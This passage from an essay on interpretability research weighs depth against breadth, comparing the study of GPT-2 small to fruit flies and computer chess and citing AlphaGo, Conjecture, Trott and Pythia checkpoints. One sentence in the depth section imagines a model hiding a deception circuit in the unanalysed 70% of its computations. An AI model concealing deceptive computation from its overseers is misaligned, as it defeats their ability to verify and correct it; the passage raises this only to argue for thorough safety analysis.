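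Ensmenger wrote that the fly had a second period of research, when geneticists brought in wild flies, and that computer chess had none. This judgement came too early. He noted that some researchers had turned to Go, which has too many possible moves for minimax, and that the best Go programs were still only advanced amateurs. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, which the Computer History Museum treats as a sign of the rise of deep learning. A year later its successor AlphaZero taught itself chess, using a neural network to decide which lines to search, much as Shannon had wanted. As with the fly, researchers revived chess after working on a different subject.

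Chess is an imperfect precedent for GPT-2 small because programs compete at chess, while researchers try to explain GPT-2 small. But Ensmenger puts more blame on the way minimax came to define chess than on the game itself. The corresponding danger in interpretability is that researchers will keep refining methods that score well on a few familiar circuits, whether or not those methods explain anything else.

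### Depth or breadth

The case for studying the same models is that explanations take a long time to get right. Several teams had to study the same kind of network before they understood how it handled group operations. Thorough explanations also matter for safety. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could exist in the other 70%. Even GPT-2 small is far from fully explained, and researchers who each study a different model may never explain any of them as well.

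The argument for studying many language models is that studying only one cannot show which of its features are unique to it. Automation could make this more practical, since AI systems may soon find circuits in each new model quickly. Trott argues that generalization would still be necessary, because researchers would need a theory to describe how thousands of analysed models resemble each other and differ.

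The two positions are partly compatible. Conjecture argued for depth but wanted several models of different sizes, and a method developed on GPT-2 small can be tried on models chosen to differ from it. Trott adds that the choice depends on the data a study needs. Researchers who study where in a model a type of head appears need only finished models, so they can compare many designs. Those who study when it forms during training need checkpoints, so for now they have to rely on Pythia and a few alternatives, such as OLMo 2.
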